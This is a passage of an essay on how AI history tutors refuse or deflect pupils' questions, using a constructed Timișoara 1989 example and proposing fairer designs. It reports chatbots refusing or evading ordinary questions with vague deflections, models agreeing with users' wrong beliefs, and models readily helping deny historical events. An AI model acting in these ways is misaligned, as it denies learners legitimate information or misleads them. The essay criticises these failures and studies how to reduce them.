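*Beyond the Single Turn* surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. All were in the United States, and only 13 of the users had experienced a refusal when seeking support. Someone in distress needs different things from a chatbot than a pupil doing homework, so the results are at best a source of ideas for AI history tutors.

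One user mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. He would have preferred it to ask what he meant. An AI history tutor could likewise ask a pupil why she wants to know how to make a prisoner talk, because she may be studying the secret police. But answering takes time, and if the tutor asks only some pupils to explain themselves, the checks become another form of unequal treatment.

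Users also preferred refusals that didn't blame them. One user liked a chatbot that said it was "still learning how to talk about this topic". A tutor should say this only if it is true. If its operator has told it to avoid a subject, an honest reply would be, "That's a fair question, but this tutor isn't set up to discuss it."

The same user had come to prefer blunt refusals to gentle changes of subject, which she called "camouflage", because she could at least recognize a blunt refusal. Her complaint applies to the short answer in the Timișoara example, which hides a refusal behind sympathetic words.

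Being told to see a doctor made another user feel "infantilized", since he had obviously thought of that. A pupil told to ask her teacher could feel the same way. Some of the professionals suggested offering people a choice of services. A tutor could similarly offer to help the pupil write a question for her teacher or find a museum that might have the answer.

The pupil should normally decide whether her teacher sees the question. In their position paper *When Learning Signals Become Safety Signals*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) distinguish between what an educational AI should keep private, what a student may choose to share, and what must go to a responsible adult. A question about the shootings belongs in the second group, while a report of abuse at home belongs in the third. Passing a question on helps only if the teacher knows the history and has time to answer, and some teachers share the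 prejudices a good tutor would avoid.

#### Leaving some questions open

A tutor can also do too much of a pupil's thinking. In *From Explanatory Closure to Constrained Narrative*, Guo, Duan and Wang examined four simulated conversations about how a Canadian museum represents Indigenous peoples. They designed the student's messages, and the free version of ChatGPT answered them.

In one conversation, ChatGPT explained the roles of colonial history and community authority, then condensed the problem into a polished definition for the student's assignment. In another, the student wanted to express her hesitation about who has the right to explain the museum's objects. ChatGPT rewrote her sentence in such academic language that she asked how to tell which ideas were still hers. When she asked for guidance without a ready-made interpretation, it told her to pick out her main points and draft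 several versions herself.

Guo and colleagues propose "constrained narrative", a style of help that avoids settling questions too early when the learner still needs to explore them. The proposal is based on 16 replies, and the study involved no real learners. It could also be used to excuse vague answers such as "It was a sad and complicated time", which leaves every question open and teaches nothing. A history tutor should give a clear answer where the evidence is clear, and let the pupil weigh the evidence where it isn't. This should apply to every pupil, because giving the city pupil facts and the village pupil only questions would be as unfair as refusing to answer only the village pupil.

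### One refusal rewritten

In the Timișoara example, the second pupil asks why soldiers fired on demonstrators in December 1989 and reads:

> It was a sad and complicated time. Ask your teacher.

A better reply, also constructed, might be:

> In December 1989, people in Timișoara gathered to stop the government from evicting László Tőkés, a Hungarian pastor who had criticised it. The crowd grew and began to protest against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. People were tired of hunger, cold and fear. Ceaușescu ordered the army and police to crush the protests, and soldiers fired on the crowds and killed dozens of people. The evidence for this is strong. Historians still disagree about how Ceaușescu lost power a few days later. Some think other communist leaders had planned to remove him. Others think these leaders acted only once the people had risen. I can't tell you who gave the order on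 each street because my sources don't show it. If you like, I can help you write a question about it for your teacher. Suppose a soldier and a demonstrator describe the shooting differently. What would you want to know before deciding whom to believe?

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| It names who fired, who gave the orders and who died | The old reply described a mood and left out the people involved |
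| It explains the protests and Ceaușescu's response | The pupil asked why the soldiers fired |
| It uses short sentences and explains who people were | A weak reader gets easier wording without losing the facts |
| It separates the shootings from the coup theory | She learns about a real dispute without coming to doubt that soldiers killed people |
| It says what it can't answer, and why | The limit lies in the sources, so she has no reason to think her question was wrong |
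| It offers help with a question for the teacher | She has something specific to ask, and can decline |
| It ends with a question about evidence | She already has the facts she needs to think about it |
| It doesn't mention her school, income or ethnicity | None of them changes why the soldiers fired |

Nobody has tried this reply on pupils. It is much longer than the original, so a struggling reader might give up halfway. The tutor could show the first paragraph and offer the rest, but then only pupils who ask for more would learn about the coup theory. The tutor should therefore split the reply only for the whole class or because of a pupil's own reading results.

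### In the system

#### Who writes the instructions

An operator can change a tutor's instructions more easily than a developer can retrain its model, and teachers could help write those instructions. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) provides evidence from real learners that such involvement can work. But the learners were university students, the trial was not specific to history, and an average gain in learning could hide a gap between groups.

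Teachers can also write bad instructions. A cautious teacher might add "avoid upsetting topics" and block much of the syllabus. The operator should test new instructions on a list of ordinary history questions before pupils use them.

Technology and Society's *Framing the Machine* proposes that educators, ministries and communities govern transparent software that filters and explains AI replies to children. This would at least make the rules visible. But every extra filter could block more questions, and a ministry that controls the filter can control which version of history pupils read.

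#### Keeping identity out of the safety decision

A tutor could handle a question in separate steps:

1. The software decides whether the question is safe to answer, using only the question and the pupil's age group.
2. The model lists the facts and disputes that a good answer must include.
3. The software adds the pupil's language and reading level, and the model writes the answer.
4. A final check compares the answer with the list and restores anything missing.

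The first step keeps students' identity out of the safety decision, and the others let their profile change how the lesson is taught but not what it covers.

These steps are all proposals, but the dialect study by Haq and Saldías gives some support to the first. Gemma evaded far fewer prompts when they contained no biography, although few of its evasions were clearly about safety.

Even if a developer removes "Roma" from the profile, the word will still appear in questions about Roma. The guardrails that Stranisci and colleagues audited flagged sentences about some groups more often than others, so the developer would have to correct the guardrail as well.

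A model may also guess who is writing. Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher (2026), in *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation*, asked GPT-4o to guess whether men or women had written negative reviews of doctors. With an ordinary prompt it was right 53% of the time, about the same as chance. When the prompt told it to consider emotion and style, accuracy rose to 62%, and to 70% for the reviews where it cited those clues. Hiding a pupil's identity from a model therefore doesn't guarantee that identity won't affect its answers.

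The third and fourth steps have a different weakness, since a full list of facts may overwhelm a beginner. A teacher can set a shorter list for the whole class, and a pupil can ask for more. The profile should also leave out a pupil's opinions. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, warn that models tend to agree with users' beliefs, even wrong ones, which is a particular concern for people who know little about the subject.

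#### When identity is useful

A tutor that ignores a pupil's identity can also deprive her of help. A tutor told that she speaks Romani at home could explain a difficult Romanian word, and one told about her family's history could suggest that she interview her grandmother.

Dunivin and colleagues argue that AI systems should use "bias negotiation" rather than simply suppress identity. In this approach, a system works out whether identity matters in a given case and lets the user challenge its decision. It weighs "harm by omission", which comes from ignoring identity, against "harm by invocation", such as stereotyping. It can then ask a question, set identity aside and say why, express uncertainty, add historical context, revise its decision when corrected, or refuse.

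A tutor could harm a Roma pupil studying the deportations of 1942 by discussing them as though nobody in her class had lost family in them (harm by omission). It could also harm her by assuming that she is grieving or by treating her as a spokesperson for all Roma (harm by invocation).

The evidence for bias negotiation comes mainly from conversations with chatbots in November 2024. Claude 3 Opus at first replied that it shouldn't consider a person's social group. When the interviewer pressed it, it wrote that awareness of the barriers girls face in mathematics could make it "a more attuned and supportive tutor". A chatbot's account of how it would teach is weak evidence of how it does teach, especially after such prompting. Dunivin and colleagues also found that the chatbots applied their principles inconsistently, and recommend comparing different versions of a system in real use.

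Bias negotiation is a poor basis for deciding whether to answer a history question, because it gives the model a reason to treat the two pupils in the Timișoara example differently. It is more promising for deciding how to help once both pupils have the facts. The tutor could ask every pupil the same optional question, such as "Does your family or town have a connection with these events?" The tutor then wouldn't have to guess a pupil's ethnicity, and the company wouldn't need to store the answer.

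However, a pupil can't mention a connection she doesn't know about. Dunivin and colleagues put this problem to DeepSeek's chatbot and received the suggestion to tell users what others have faced and let them decide whether it applies to them. In a history lesson, the tutor could tell every pupil what happened to Roma wherever it is relevant, so that nobody has to identify herself to learn it.

#### Using approved sources

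Many AI tutors can search a set of chosen documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. This method could help most with national history. In *Lost in Historical Time*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving history exams from 2023 to 2025. The models scored close to full marks overall but did consistently worse on Polish history than on global history. Romanian history may have the same problem, because it too probably makes up a small part of the training data.

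Giving an AI tutor approved sources doesn't guarantee a correct or thoughtful answer. In *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, Werner (2026) put five questions from a school textbook to four versions of an AI assistant. The two versions that could draw on the textbook gave answers that sounded more like it and were better organised for teaching. A version of ChatGPT without the textbook, told to act as an analytical researcher, weighed arguments against explicit criteria more than they did. Werner also found that an otherwise coherent answer that seemed to rest on the source could still contain a wrong historical fact. This was a small pilot study without pupils.

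The approved sources may also be poor. Most of the Romanian textbooks that Medeleanu read don't discuss Romani slavery, so a tutor restricted to those books would have to refuse a question about it or answer badly. The Council of Europe's *Questions and Answers* (2020) cites research on how textbooks represent Roma as one reason for the Council's recommendation on Roma history. A school could add work by Romani historians to the approved sources. It could also let the tutor go beyond them, as long as the tutor tells the pupil when it does.

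#### Training models to answer safely in part

Developers can train a model to give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing the whole question. Training examples for history could explain who killed whom and why, without gruesome detail. Developers could also include the same question under different user profiles and mark down any reply that leaves out facts given to another profile.

Partial answers can leave out too much, as OpenAI's "safe-completions" often do with historical atrocities. If the people or models that rate replies prefer bland ones, safe-completion training will produce more answers like "It was a sad and complicated time". Raters therefore need a checklist of facts, written by historians, as well as rules about harmful content.

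Training a model to refuse less may also make it more willing to help people lie about the past, which the models that Ortu and colleagues tested already did readily. The training data should therefore include difficult questions that the model should answer, as well as requests to deny historical events that it should refuse. The developer should run the same paired test before and after training, because the overall refusal rate can fall while the gap between two pupils stays the same.
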